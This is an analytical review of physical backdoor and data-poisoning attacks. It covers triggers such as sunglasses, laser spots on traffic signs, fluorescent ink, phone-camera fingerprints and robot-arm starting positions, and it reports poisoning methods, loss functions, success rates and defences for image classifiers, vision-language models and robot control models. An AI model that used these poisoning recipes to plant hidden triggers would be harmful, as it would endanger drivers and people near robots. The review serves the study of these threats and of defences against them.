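| Phone, all layers | 56.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 61.5 | 32.2 |

Gradient and feature matching almost always succeeded on faces, whichever layers the owner retrained. A trigger such as a tennis ball or a phone can appear anywhere in a picture at any size, which makes it harder to learn than an object with a fixed place on the face. Retraining all the layers also weakened the attack on animals considerably, perhaps because the representations changed more during training.

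Pasted objects, even sunglasses, worked poorly as triggers when the owner retrained the whole network. Wenger and colleagues found that pasted sunglasses worked about as well as photographed ones, but their main tests poisoned a quarter of the training data. The difference between a pasted object and a real one seems to matter more with only 30 poisoned images.

Dao and colleagues write that their attacks consistently beat real photographs with false labels on the animal task, but this holds only when the owner retrains just the last layer. When the owner retrains the whole network, only gradient matching does better, and its 2.3-point lead with the tennis ball is smaller than the variation between runs.

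They argue that distillation leads because it teaches the network general features of the object, while false labels make it memorise particular pictures. A simpler explanation is that the distilling attacker used more photographs. The attacker with false labels could add only about 30, while the distilling attacker drew on half of all the photographs of cats with the object, or more than 200 on average. The attacker with false labels could have added all of them too, but this would have raised the poisoning rate.

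Dao and colleagues also made the test too easy by measuring success on all the photographs of the object, including the half they had used to prepare the poison. This hardly matters for sunglasses. Even if gradient matching worked on every photograph from that half, it must have worked on at least 98% of the others to reach 99.1% overall. For the phone, the same calculation allows a rate as low as 23% on new photographs. The true rate is probably well above that, but the published average isn't enough to calculate it.

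The results for each object come from three training runs on a single randomly chosen pair of source and target, whereas Wenger and colleagues averaged over ten targets. The near-perfect face results therefore show that one particular person could pass as one other person, and some pairs may be harder.

An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), reported much lower success on animals. In the 2026 version, with the tennis ball and all layers retrained, gradient matching succeeded 75.3% of the time in the main test but 64.6% in a separate one, although both poisoned 10% of the koala pictures and set the same limit on pixel changes. In the separate test, success rose from 16.5% when 2.5% of the class was poisoned to 93.2% when 30% was.

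### Other people and similar objects

The employee in the example wants to be the only person who can use the backdoor. But the 2024 version reports that other people with the trigger, and objects that look like the trigger, can also activate the backdoor.

The method makes such accidents likely. Its objective rewards the target's label when the employee wears the sunglasses and correct labels on ordinary images, but it has no term for a colleague in the same sunglasses. The photographs that the attacker distils always show both the employee's face and the sunglasses, so the altered images may carry features of each, and a colleague in sunglasses shares some of those features.

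Wenger and colleagues reduced such accidents by adding correctly labelled pictures of other people wearing similar objects. The employee could do the same, but sunglasses would then appear in the training data.

The success rates in the 2026 paper cover only the source person with the chosen object, or cats in the animal test. They don't measure how often the backdoor would activate by accident. In an office where many people own sunglasses, misidentifying a few of them as the chief executive could expose the attack before the employee had used it.

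### What the attacker must know

Dao and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker, who has access to the training data, can alter some of the target's images and knows the architecture of the owner's network (the arrangement of its layers). The attacker also needs photographs of the source class with the object. In the face collection, half of the photographs of one person wearing one object is about 70 on average. An employee could take that many of himself in an afternoon, whereas Wenger and colleagues' main attack required photographs of everyone the network had to recognise.

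Altering the executive's photographs is harder. The employee can easily alter his own, but those belong to the wrong class. He would need access to the company's collection or to a source where the company gets pictures of the executive.

The attacker needs to know the victim network's architecture. Dao and colleagues prepared poisoned koala pictures on each of four architectures, then trained all four on the results. Gradient matching succeeded between 21.5% and 91.5% of the time when the architectures matched, and at most 2.4% of the time when they differed.

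Preparing the pictures on all four designs together raised the success rates to between 37.2% and 93.7%. Dao and colleagues present this as a black-box result, but the owner's design was always one of the four. The test therefore shows that an attacker who doesn't know the exact design can use a list of candidates that includes it, but not that the attack works on a design left off the list.

In the 2020 comparison, this attack would get a "Yes" under "Knowledge of DNN" and a "No" under "Label poisoning", like the attacks by Turner and colleagues and the reflection attack. The "Yes" is much better justified for this attack, because the others still worked on a network with a different design from the surrogate's. It would get a "No" under "Physically generated", like Chen and colleagues' glasses, because the poisoned images are edited files.

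### Narcissus, a trigger designed for the target class

An attacker who can choose the trigger needs less knowledge. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who has only images of the target class and a general idea of the task. Someone attacking a face recognition system, for instance, would not need to know who else was registered.

Turner and colleagues had altered the poisoned images to make the target class harder to recognise. Narcissus does the opposite. It looks for one pattern that, when added to images of the target class, makes a surrogate network even more confident of their label:

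$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \sum_{(x,t) \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

Here $D_t$ contains the attacker's images of target class $t$, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed patterns, such as those that change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The resulting pattern works like a concentrated feature of the class. When the attacker adds it to a few images of the class, the network readily learns to associate the pattern with the label.

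The attacker first trains the surrogate on public images of other classes, then on images of the target class. For a network that recognised 83 public figures, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on a collection of celebrities that included none of them.

Three poisoned photographs were enough for a 99.9% success rate on those faces. On CIFAR-10, 25 images gave 97.4%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, 50 images gave 85.8%. In all these tests, Zeng and colleagues tripled the pattern's strength when they used the backdoor. Narcissus did far worse in Yang and colleagues' comparison, which allowed only fainter changes, so the figures depend heavily on how strong the pattern is allowed to be.

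Narcissus also worked across network designs, with a success rate of at least 82% in all nine combinations of surrogate and victim that Zeng and colleagues tried. Dao and colleagues' attack has to train the network to respond to an object unrelated to the target class, which may be why its success depends so much on the network's design.

### A bullfrog patch on a phone screen

These results are all digital. For a physical test, Zeng and colleagues replaced the full-image pattern with a small square patch covering about 1.6% of a Tiny-ImageNet picture. They designed the patch to work at random positions, angles and shades of colour. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* had similarly flipped and shrunk its triggers to prepare a network for a moving camera. Zeng and colleagues then pasted the patch onto 50 pictures of bullfrogs and trained a network with these pictures in its training data.

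To use the backdoor, they displayed the patch on a phone in front of a camera. Screenshots from a video show the network's output changing to "bullfrog". Two other networks, poisoned with a white square and a square of random noise, did not respond to their triggers in this way.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the attack can "robustly generalize to the physical world". The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because they report no success rate and don't say how many objects, distances or angles they tried. Dao and colleagues also object to the test's lack of detail in the 2024 version of their paper. The 2026 paper adds that the patch is conspicuous, unlike an ordinary object. The patch is also visible in the poisoned training pictures, so anyone who looked through the bullfrog pictures would see 50 with a coloured square, although all the labels would be correct.

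Zeng and colleagues designed the patch to look like a bullfrog to a network, so it might fool even a network trained without poisoned images, as an adversarial sticker does. Comparing the patch with the white square and the random noise can't rule this out, because neither resembles a bullfrog. Testing the same patch on a clean network would have shown whether it works without poisoning.

Zeng and colleagues call their attack the first workable one of this kind, and Dao and colleagues describe theirs as a new paradigm. Li and colleagues' LED lamp attack had already combined a physical trigger with correct labels in 2020, though their physical test involved no training. Dao and colleagues' face results are the best evidence so far that a network can learn a backdoor from correctly labelled images and then respond to a real object.

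### Defences tested against both attacks

Correct labels are meant to get poisoned images past a person who inspects the training data. Dao and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, but they also write that a strict limit on each pixel often leaves noticeable noise in pictures of faces. They developed a smoother version to address this, but the results in their main table come from the strict limit. A casual viewer would not see the trigger objects, but the data still contain traces of them. When Dao and colleagues magnified the changes, the outlines of the sunglasses and the beard appeared in the faces, and several ball-like shapes appeared in a koala picture.

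Dao and colleagues tested 15 automatic defences and report that most failed. Spectral Signatures and a related filter found some of the poisoned images but often flagged many clean ones. Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a network using a copy retrained on clean data, was effective. An owner with some trusted images could therefore remove this backdoor without finding the poisoned ones.

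Zeng and colleagues tested five defences on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse flagged no class as suspicious. Fine-Pruning lowered the attack's success rate from 97.1% to 90.8% at best. I-BAU, which alternates between searching for triggers and training the network to ignore them, had erratic results even after 100 rounds. It began to remove genuine features of the classes before removing the trigger, so accuracy on clean images fell.

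Li, Koren and colleagues' method, which sets aside images that a network learns unusually early, also failed. With 25 poisoned bird pictures in the training set, it set aside only three bird pictures, none of them poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time.

The fifth defence looks for fine-grained patterns that rarely occur in photographs, and it detected every image with the trigger. Zeng and colleagues then restricted Narcissus to smoother patterns, which reduced the detection rate to 59%. The smoother trigger succeeded 90.3% of the time, but it required 400 poisoned images instead of 25 and lowered clean accuracy by more than two points.

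None of these five tests used the patch from the phone screen. That matters most for Neural Cleanse, which Zeng and colleagues say failed because the digital pattern covers the whole picture. The physical patch is compact, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse is designed to find, so the physical version of Narcissus may be easier to detect than the digital one.

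## Lasers, fluorescent ink and camera noise as triggers

Sunglasses or a coloured patch can trigger a backdoor for as long as they stay in view, even when the attacker doesn't want them to. Light gives the attacker more control. In LaserGuider, an attack by Xu and colleagues, the attacker triggers the backdoor by projecting a laser spot onto a traffic sign from a distance, and can remove the trigger by switching the laser off.

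### A laser spot on a traffic sign

The attacker publishes a poisoned set of traffic-sign pictures and waits for a developer to train a network on it. Xu and colleagues started with 16,130 training pictures of Chinese signs in 66 classes. They copied 806 of them (5%), used a computer rather than a real laser to add a laser spot to each copy, and falsely labelled every copy "stop and yield".

Researchers tested a neural network with real lasers on city streets. One person stood more than 30 metres from a sign and projected a laser spot onto it, while another photographed the sign with a phone from 5 to 30 metres away. This produced 676 photographs with a red, green or blue spot.

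At first the attack succeeded less than 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues then adjusted the position, size, transparency and central brightness of the simulated spots. Position mattered most. When the spots appeared at random places in the training pictures, the network learned to respond wherever the laser fell, much as networks did with the shifting squares in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*.

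| Laser | Photographs | Success on ResNet-34 (%) | Success on ViT (%) | Success on GoogLeNet (%) | Success on YOLOv8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 235 | 90.5 | 70.7 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Green | 224 | 93.2 | 90.3 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| Blue | 217 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 89.8 | 96.5 |

The backdoored ResNet-34 classified about 96% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.8% for a network without the backdoor. The network without the backdoor never classified a sign with a laser spot as "stop and yield", so the backdoor accounts for the whole effect. Many of the earlier physical tests lacked this check.

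The success rates are slightly too high because Xu and colleagues chose the best simulated spots by testing them on the same 676 photographs. With over 200 photographs per colour, this probably adds a few percentage points at most and can't explain a rise from under 40% to over 90%. Choosing the spots this way also means that the attacker needs some photographs of real laser spots to tune the simulated ones.

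Xu and colleagues allow the attacker to know the victim's network, and they tuned the spots on a ResNet-34, the same design they then attacked. They also reused those settings on different designs, shown in the other columns. Success there varied more but stayed above 70%, so tuning on a surrogate model is enough.

Replacing 10 to 50 of the simulated pictures with photographs of real spots lowered the success rate. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because simulated spots vary more in appearance. Dao and colleagues, however, found that pasted-in tennis balls and phones worked much less well than real ones. The results may differ because a spot of light is easier to imitate than a solid object.

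The attacker can also wait until the attack to choose which wrong answer the network gives. Xu and colleagues trained one network to label photographs with a red spot "stop and yield" and those with a green spot "speed limit", which worked 80.3% and 84.9% of the time respectively. A network trained on only one of these colours gave the attacker's label to at most 5% of the photographs with the other colour.

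Some failures came from the laser itself. An overexposed blue spot looked like a slanted arrow, and the network classified the sign as a "motor vehicle lane" sign. Xu and colleagues write that lasers withstand bright light, rain and fog, but they report no separate tests in these conditions and note that strong daylight makes the spot look more transparent.

Another defence finds laser spots by their known colour and shape and fills them in from the surrounding pixels. The attack still succeeded more than 48% of the time, and normal accuracy fell by 14% because the defence misclassified parts of signs as laser spots. Spectral Signatures found only 8% of the poisoned pictures.

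### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that people can see a laser and may trace it to its source, and proposes fluorescent ink instead. The ink is transparent in ordinary light and glows red under ultraviolet light, which people cannot see. The glow is visible, so Yuan and colleagues made the trigger a small heart that could pass for graffiti.

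The attacker has to touch the sign once to apply the ink. After that, they only need to shine a lamp on it, without touching the sign or the victim's car.

The attacker also controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model, as in BadNets. Yuan and colleagues photographed the glowing ink hearts under different conditions and simulated the conditions in between with video interpolation, which generates the frames between two pictures. They then pasted the hearts into existing pictures of traffic signs, rather than photographing them on those signs.

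Yuan and colleagues attacked two object detectors, which locate and identify signs in an image, and two vision-language models, which answer questions about an image. They tried to make the models miss a sign, identify a blank board as a stop sign, or identify a different sign as a stop sign.

For the detectors, they changed the labels. A vision-language model learns from written answers, so they used a language model to rewrite correct answers into false ones. One question asked what the sign was and another what the vehicle should do. For a speed-limit sign with a glowing heart, the false answers named a stop sign and told the vehicle to stop. The loss for one answer is

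$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(r_t \mid x, q, r_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $r_t$ the next piece of the answer and $r_{<t}$ everything before it. Training on a false answer makes each piece of it more probable when the heart is in the image. This is label poisoning with sentences in place of class names.

The physical test used 104 phone photographs, taken with the phone and the lamp both five metres from the sign. Each cell below gives two success rates in per cent, first for models trained on a German collection of signs (GTSRB), then for models trained on another collection (TSRD).

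| Goal | Faster R-CNN (detector) | YOLOv11 (detector) | LLaVA-1.5 (vision-language) | MiniGPT-4 (vision-language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlook a sign | 99.0 / 96.2 | 98.1 / 97.1 | 100 / 95.2 | 97.1 / 94.2 |
| See a sign on a blank board | 97.1 / 99.0 | 96.2 / 97.1 | 95.2 / 96.2 | 94.2 / 98.1 |
| Misread a sign | 100 / 100 | 96.2 / 97.1 | 100 / 100 | 96.2 / 99.0 |

The vision-language models were about as vulnerable as the detectors. The backdoor barely affected performance on clean images, lowering the detectors' average score by 0.14 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences between the two collections to the number of classes in each, but the largest difference amounts to five photographs, too few to support an explanation.

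Bright surroundings weaken the glow. In the brightest light tested, the attack's success rate at making a model misread a sign was between 83.7% and 90.4% on the three models reported. In fog it was between 87.5% and 92.3% on all four. The lamp's distance made little difference up to five metres, but the attack may fail when the lamp is more than 20 metres from the sign, whereas the person with the laser stood more than 20 metres away.

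The entry under "Knowledge of DNN" would be "Yes", since the attacker trains the model. The attack may need less access than that, because its poison consists of images with false labels or answers, which an outsider could supply as data. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the false answers needn't come from the victim's model. When they rewrote answers from a different model and poisoned more than 4% of the data, the attack on MiniGPT-4 succeeded over 79% of the time.

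### From photographs to a moving car

The laser and heart tests measured success on individual photographs. A car films a sign continuously as it approaches at speed, so the picture blurs and the angle changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested the same kind of ink in *ITPATCH*, filming a sign from a car moving at up to 15 km/h on a closed road.

| Model | Success with the car standing still (%) | Success at 15 km/h (%) |
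|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (detector) | 98 | 83 |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 91 | 77 |
| ResNet50 | 99 | 93 |
| VGG13 | 98 | 87 |
| Small CNN | 100 | 97 |
| GoogLeNet | 100 | 83 |

This was an adversarial attack with calculated patterns of ink, not a backdoor attack, so the attacker needs no access to the training data. The result reveals a gap in *FIGhost*, which does not report how clean models respond to the glowing heart. A clean model would be unlikely to classify nearly every sign with a heart as a stop sign, but the glow itself, rather than the backdoor, might cause some of the failures to detect a sign.

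The success rates fell by up to 17 points at a speed slower than most cyclists ride. The effect at 50 km/h is hard to predict from this result, as is the effect on a backdoor, which might tolerate blur better or worse than a calculated pattern.

The test also didn't use the car's own software. Yuan and colleagues ran the film through models on a separate computer and counted the frames in which the attack succeeded. A car that filmed 30 frames a second at 50 km/h would record about 43 frames over the last 20 metres before a sign. Its software might combine these frames or compare the sign with a stored map, a defence that Yuan and colleagues recommend. A success rate per frame therefore doesn't show whether the car would brake. Both ink papers acknowledge that the tests covered the recognition models and not a complete vehicle.

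### A phone as the trigger

The trigger can also come from the camera, with nothing added to the scene. Small manufacturing flaws make some pixels of a sensor slightly more sensitive than others. *Testing Robustness of Camera Fingerprint (PRNU) Detectors* (2021) describes the resulting picture with an equation that amounts to

$$I_{\text{out}} = (1 + K)\, I_{\text{in}} + N$$

Here $I_{\text{in}}$ is the light that reaches a pixel, $K$ is that pixel's deviation and $N$ is noise from other sources. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive records 202 instead of 200 in a bright picture and 101 instead of 100 in a darker one. The pattern of deviations stays the same from picture to picture, so it can identify the camera.

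Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, trained networks to give the target label to any photo taken with one specific phone. (A different team wrote the 2021 overview of backdoor attacks.) They took 20,000 pictures of ten kinds of object with ten phones and used half of them for training. They also took 1,500 pictures of other objects for testing.

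Guo and colleagues poisoned the 1,000 training pictures from the trigger phone by giving them all the target label, without changing any pixels. About 900 of these labels were wrong, since roughly a tenth of the pictures already showed the target object.

The attacker controls both the data and the training, and seems to need that control. Ordinary networks attend to the objects in a picture and tend to miss faint traces of the camera. Guo and colleagues therefore began by training a network to recognise the trigger phone. They built parts of it into a second network, the teacher, which learned both the objects and the backdoor. Finally, they trained an ordinary network, the student, to imitate the teacher:

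$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{poisoned}} + \lambda\, \| F - \Lambda \|^2$$

The first two terms are the usual sums over clean and poisoned pictures. In the third, $F$ is the student's representation of a picture, $\Lambda$ is the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the student has to match the teacher. The finished student has a standard design that would not make a customer suspicious.

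| Student network | Clean accuracy, honest (%) | Clean accuracy, backdoored (%) | Success on the ten kinds of object (%) | Success on other objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.6 | 91.6 | 96.5 | 94.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 95.1 |
| VGG11 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 95.1 |

Guo and colleagues say that changing only the labels may lead an ordinary network to memorise the pictures, but their results table has no success rate for this simpler attack, so it is unclear how much the teacher helps.

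It's also doubtful that sensor noise is the trigger. Guo and colleagues count traces of the software that reconstructs colours and compresses the file as part of a camera's fingerprint. Their ten phones were all different models, so the network could have learned to recognise each phone model's software rather than the individual phone. They also cropped each picture to the object, which moves the sensor's fixed pattern to a different place in every crop. Traces of software appear all over a picture and would survive cropping better. If the software is the trigger, anyone with the same model of phone could activate the backdoor by accident.

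Someone has to take the picture with the right phone, but the attacker can then send it from anywhere. This suits services where people upload their own photographs. Guo and colleagues mention face recognition and self-driving cars as settings where an attacker can't edit the image, but those systems usually have a fixed camera. The attacker would have to replace it with one that has the trigger fingerprint, and the new camera would keep the backdoor active all the time.

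### Different meanings of "physical"

Researchers disagree about which attacks count as physical. Guo and colleagues call a 2020 attack that used simulated reflections the first physical backdoor attack, while Yuan and colleagues list it as digital.

In the 2020 comparison, "Physically generated" seems to refer to the poisoned training images. On that reading, the laser attack would get a "No" because the laser spots in its training images were drawn. The ink attack would probably also get a "No", since its hearts were photographed but then pasted into the images. Only the phone attack would clearly get a "Yes", although it adds nothing physical to the scene. All three would get a "Yes" under "Label poisoning".

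Triggers also differ in whether people can notice them and whether the attacker can turn them off, as two further studies show.

*Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses chipped paint on a sign as one trigger and a coloured filter on the car's camera as another. The attacker supplies falsely labelled images with simulated triggers and doesn't know the victim's network. In photographs of real signs, the paint worked 91.5% to 93.5% of the time and the filters 90.5% to 96.2%. The attacker must touch the sign to add the paint or the car to fit the filter, and the trigger stays until someone removes it.

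Such triggers could easily go off by accident. In digital tests, random chips or filters activated the backdoor 76% to 88% of the time. Jiang and colleagues reduced this rate to almost zero by adding correctly labelled pictures with random chips and filters to the training data.

In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) attacked a system whose camera records only changes in brightness. A steady light soon vanishes from such a camera's output, so their trigger has to flash. They trained the network on simulated flashes with false labels, then shone real lights at the camera. An ordinary torch had to be close to the camera, while a laser pointer produced much the same trigger from various distances. In simulation, a flash that filled the picture worked almost every time if it lasted two frames near the beginning of a recording. A six-frame flash at the end worked only 25% of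 the time.

| Trigger | Trigger in the training images | Can people see it? | Where the attacker must be when using it | Can the attacker switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser spot | Simulated | Yes, while it is on | Within sight of the sign; over 30 m away in the test | Yes |
| Fluorescent ink | Photographed, then pasted in | Yes, while it glows | Anywhere, if a lamp is already near the sign | Yes, though the ink stays |
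| Phone camera | Unedited photographs | No | Anywhere, with a picture from that phone | Only by using another camera |
| Chipped paint | Simulated | Yes, as ordinary wear | Anywhere | No |
| Colour filter | Simulated | Only on the camera | Anywhere | Only by removing it |
| Flashing light | Simulated | Yes, while it flashes | Within reach of the camera with a beam of light | Yes |

The flickering LED lamp used during face registration can also be switched off, but it has to be close to the face. Whether a trigger is visible also depends on the sensor. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) uses temperature as the trigger for detectors that work with thermal cameras, and reports success rates of up to 98.38% in tests at a road junction and a car park. People may see the object that carries the trigger, but they can't see its temperature.

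Some triggers are not part of the image. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), the attacker alters a model so that it misclassifies selected inputs only when it runs on a certain kind of processor. Processors round numbers in slightly different ways, and the altered model turns these differences into a wrong answer. Because the trigger is the processor itself, an investigator who ran the same image on a machine with a different kind of processor would see nothing wrong.

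A remote light signal can also trigger an attack that needs no backdoor in the network. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware hidden inside a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser light. A coded light signal activates the malware, which then falsifies the measurements before any network receives them, so retraining or replacing the network would not remove the malware.

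## Backdoors in robot control models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot. It receives camera images, a written instruction such as "open the drawer" and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and it sends the next movement to the motors. The vision-language models in the fluorescent-ink tests, by contrast, answered questions about traffic signs in words.

### Recorded movements as labels

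Developers usually train these models by behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images, joint positions and movements. The model then learns to predict the recorded movements by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(a_t \mid I_t,\, T,\, s_t\big)$$

where $I_t$ is the image at time $t$, $T$ the instruction, $s_t$ the joint positions and $a_t$ the recorded movement. This is the classifier's objective with a movement in place of the class label. In OpenVLA, a widely used public model, a movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

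To poison a label in a robot control model's training data, an attacker replaces the recorded movement. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark also run on physical robots, includes an attack that replaces a demonstration's whole series of movements with one the attacker has chosen.

An attacker can also poison the training data without changing the recorded movements. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a small red square to recorded frames of a simulated driving game in which the driver was accelerating. They altered 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. The trained model then accelerated in 96% of frames with the square, compared with 31% for a model trained on clean data, and its score in ordinary driving hardly changed.

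Turner and colleagues found that a plain trigger with correct labels mostly failed on photographs. Such a trigger may work better in driving because a single frame of a road often doesn't show whether to accelerate or do nothing, so the trigger still helps the model predict the label late in training. When Kalra and colleagues put the square in every frame labeled "accelerate", normal driving collapsed, as in Turner and colleagues' test of a fully poisoned class.

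Timing also matters, because a wrong movement changes what the robot sees next. When the square appeared in at most 100 randomly chosen frames, the average driving score fell from 833 to 795. When the attacker chose frames in which the model's confidence in some other action, such as a sharp turn, was very high, the score fell to about −4,700.

The trigger can be an object in view, as with image classifiers. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting these backdoors, shows a real robot that has been told to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant is on the table, the robot picks up a knife instead. This is a single recording, so it gives no success rate. A robot also measures its own body, and an attacker can use those measurements as a trigger.

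### The starting position as a trigger

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting position of a robot arm's joints as the trigger. (This team did not write the 2021 overview or the paper on the phone-camera attack.) The attacker can alter the demonstrations on which a company fine-tunes its model, but does not know the model's design or weights and does not control its training. Later, the attacker sets the arm to a slightly unusual starting position, for example while working as a maintenance technician.

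The arm has six joints, so its normal starting position $s_0$ is a list of six angles. The attacker looks for a small shift $t$ that makes a good trigger, using a surrogate model to estimate how well each candidate would work. The search reduces

$$O(t) = \lambda_1 f_1(t) + \lambda_2 f_2(t) + \lambda_3 \|t\|^2$$

Here $f_1$ is the surrogate's loss on the false movements when the arm starts at $s_0 + t$, and $f_2$ is its loss on the correct movements when the arm starts normally. The last term keeps the shift small so that the arm doesn't look odd. In practice, the search penalises only shifts above a certain size.

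Guo and colleagues created the false movements by reversing the recorded ones. If a joint turned two degrees clockwise in the demonstration, it turns two degrees anticlockwise in the poisoned copy. Random movements worked less well. On one model, SmolVLA, they led to failure in 68% to 76% of triggered attempts, compared with 89% to 92% for reversed movements, and they lowered normal performance. The model can learn a consistent reversal of the correct movements, but random movements have no pattern to learn.

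### Results on a real arm

Guo and colleagues recorded 100 real demonstrations for each of five tasks: putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. They poisoned 10% of the demonstrations for each task and tested five models on an inexpensive 3D-printed arm. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The last column shows results for BadVLA, an earlier attack with a visible trigger.

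| Model | Tasks completed, no backdoor (%) | Tasks completed, backdoored, normal start (%) | Tasks failed, triggered start (%) | Tasks failed, BadVLA trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 82.6 | 81.3 | 95.7 | 63.9 |
| DP | 88.1 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 69.5 |
| SmolVLA | 91.3 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 64.9 |
| π0 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 72.1 |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 66.9 |

The attack counts as a success whenever the robot fails its task, so these figures include failures that would have happened without the trigger. The backdoored ACT model failed 95.7% of the time with the trigger and 18.7% of the time from a normal start, so the trigger raised its failure rate by 77 points.

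Guo and colleagues also do not report how often a model without the backdoor fails from the shifted position. The model's training demonstrations may all have begun from much the same position, so an unfamiliar starting position could cause some failures by itself.

The choice of surrogate model hardly mattered. Triggers designed on any of the five surrogates worked between 89% and 90% of the time on the three victim models tested, which supports the claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's model. However, the backdoored π0 completes 96.1% of tasks in the main results but 85.7% in a table on defences, before any defence is applied, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

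The tested defences had little effect. Removing neurons left the attack's success rate above 90%. Compressing the camera images left it at 86%, which is unsurprising because the trigger isn't in the images.

Guo and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use: a dataset's owner could plant such a trigger to recognise models trained on the dataset. In a test, the true starting position ranked first among several candidates 97.3% of the time. The models therefore respond differently to it than to the other candidates, but the paper doesn't report how often a slightly careless start would activate the backdoor by accident.

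Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, repeated the attack on SmolVLA with two other collections of demonstrations, poisoning 20% of each. It succeeded 86% of the time on one and 74% on the other. They tested the model on 100 recorded frames and fed it the altered joint positions as data, so no arm moved.

### Results in simulation

Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In the three groups of shorter tasks, the robot failed 82% to 90% of the time when it started from the trigger position, and 83% to 89% of the time with the BadVLA trigger. The starting position therefore worked better than a visible object only on the real arm. Guo and colleagues attribute this to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which affect how an object looks but not the measured angle of a joint.

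In the group of long tasks, two of the published rates are not evidence of an attack, because the backdoored ACT and DP models failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it, by the paper's own definition of success. ACT failed 51.7% of these tasks from a normal start and 45.7% from the triggered one. For DP, the figures were 53.9% and 43.2%.

### A successor to the 2020 table

Guo and colleagues compare their attack with two earlier ones under three headings.

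| Attack | Stealthy trigger | Real-world attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | No | No | No |
| An attack that adds a malicious component to the robot's software | No | Yes | No |
| State Backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Real-world attack" replaces "Physically generated". "Black-box attack" still covers knowledge of the network, but with the answers reversed. There is no longer a heading for label poisoning.

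The attacker in *BadVLA* (2025) has the model's design and weights and can change its loss function, so the "No" under "Black-box attack" is right. The second "No" is also right, because all the published tests took place in simulation, including those with a red mug and a red stick as triggers. The "No" for stealth is more a matter of opinion, since a mug on a kitchen table would not look unusual.

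*BadVLA* also shows why the missing heading matters, because its attacker needs no false movements in the training data. The attacker first changes the part of the model that processes images, so that a scene with the trigger produces a very different representation from the same scene without it. The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest on clean demonstrations only. When the trigger appears, the rest of the model receives a representation unlike any it has learned to handle, and the arm drifts off course. This is the opposite of Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor, which made two representations more alike.

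With the mug in the scene, the simulated robot completed no tasks in three of the four LIBERO groups and 5% in the fourth. Without it, the robot completed at least 95%. However, the attacker can only make the arm fail and can't choose what it does instead.

The entries for State Backdoor are correct, with some qualifications. The test on a real arm justifies the "Yes" for real-world use. But the attacker made the poisoned demonstrations by editing recordings, so the answer under the 2020 heading "Physically generated" would probably be "No". The "Yes" for stealth is based on photographs of the arm, and nobody tested whether a technician would notice the shift.

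Black-box access is also less unusual than the table suggests. A later comparison by Syeda and Elmahallawy lists the same access as the table for BadVLA and State Backdoor, but it lists three other attacks as black-box, including GoBA, the attack with the eggplant and the knife.

### FlowHijack and control over training

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with far more access than the one in State Backdoor. The attacker downloads a public model, retrains it with poisoned demonstrations and an altered loss function, and publishes the result as an improved version. As in the trojaning attack, the customer never sees the poisoned data.

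The target is π0, which builds each movement gradually out of random noise. If $A$ is the recorded movement and $\varepsilon$ the noise, training uses mixtures of the two,

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

and the model $v_\theta$ learns the direction that leads from noise to movement, which is $A - \varepsilon$. When the image $o^{+}$ contains the trigger, the attacker puts a false movement $A^{*}$ in place of $A$ and reduces

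$$L_{\text{BD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o^{+}, \tau) - (A^{*} - \varepsilon) \big\|^2$$

but only for small values of $\tau$, where the mixture is still mostly noise. A small error at this stage carries through to the finished movement. Another term in the loss keeps the speed of this process close to normal, so that the false movement doesn't look unnaturally fast or jerky.

Someone who only supplies data can't restrict the false movements to the early stage or add the second term. This may matter less than it seems, because the attack worked about as often without the second term, so the term only disguises the movement. The main experiments don't show whether false demonstrations alone, with ordinary training, would be enough.

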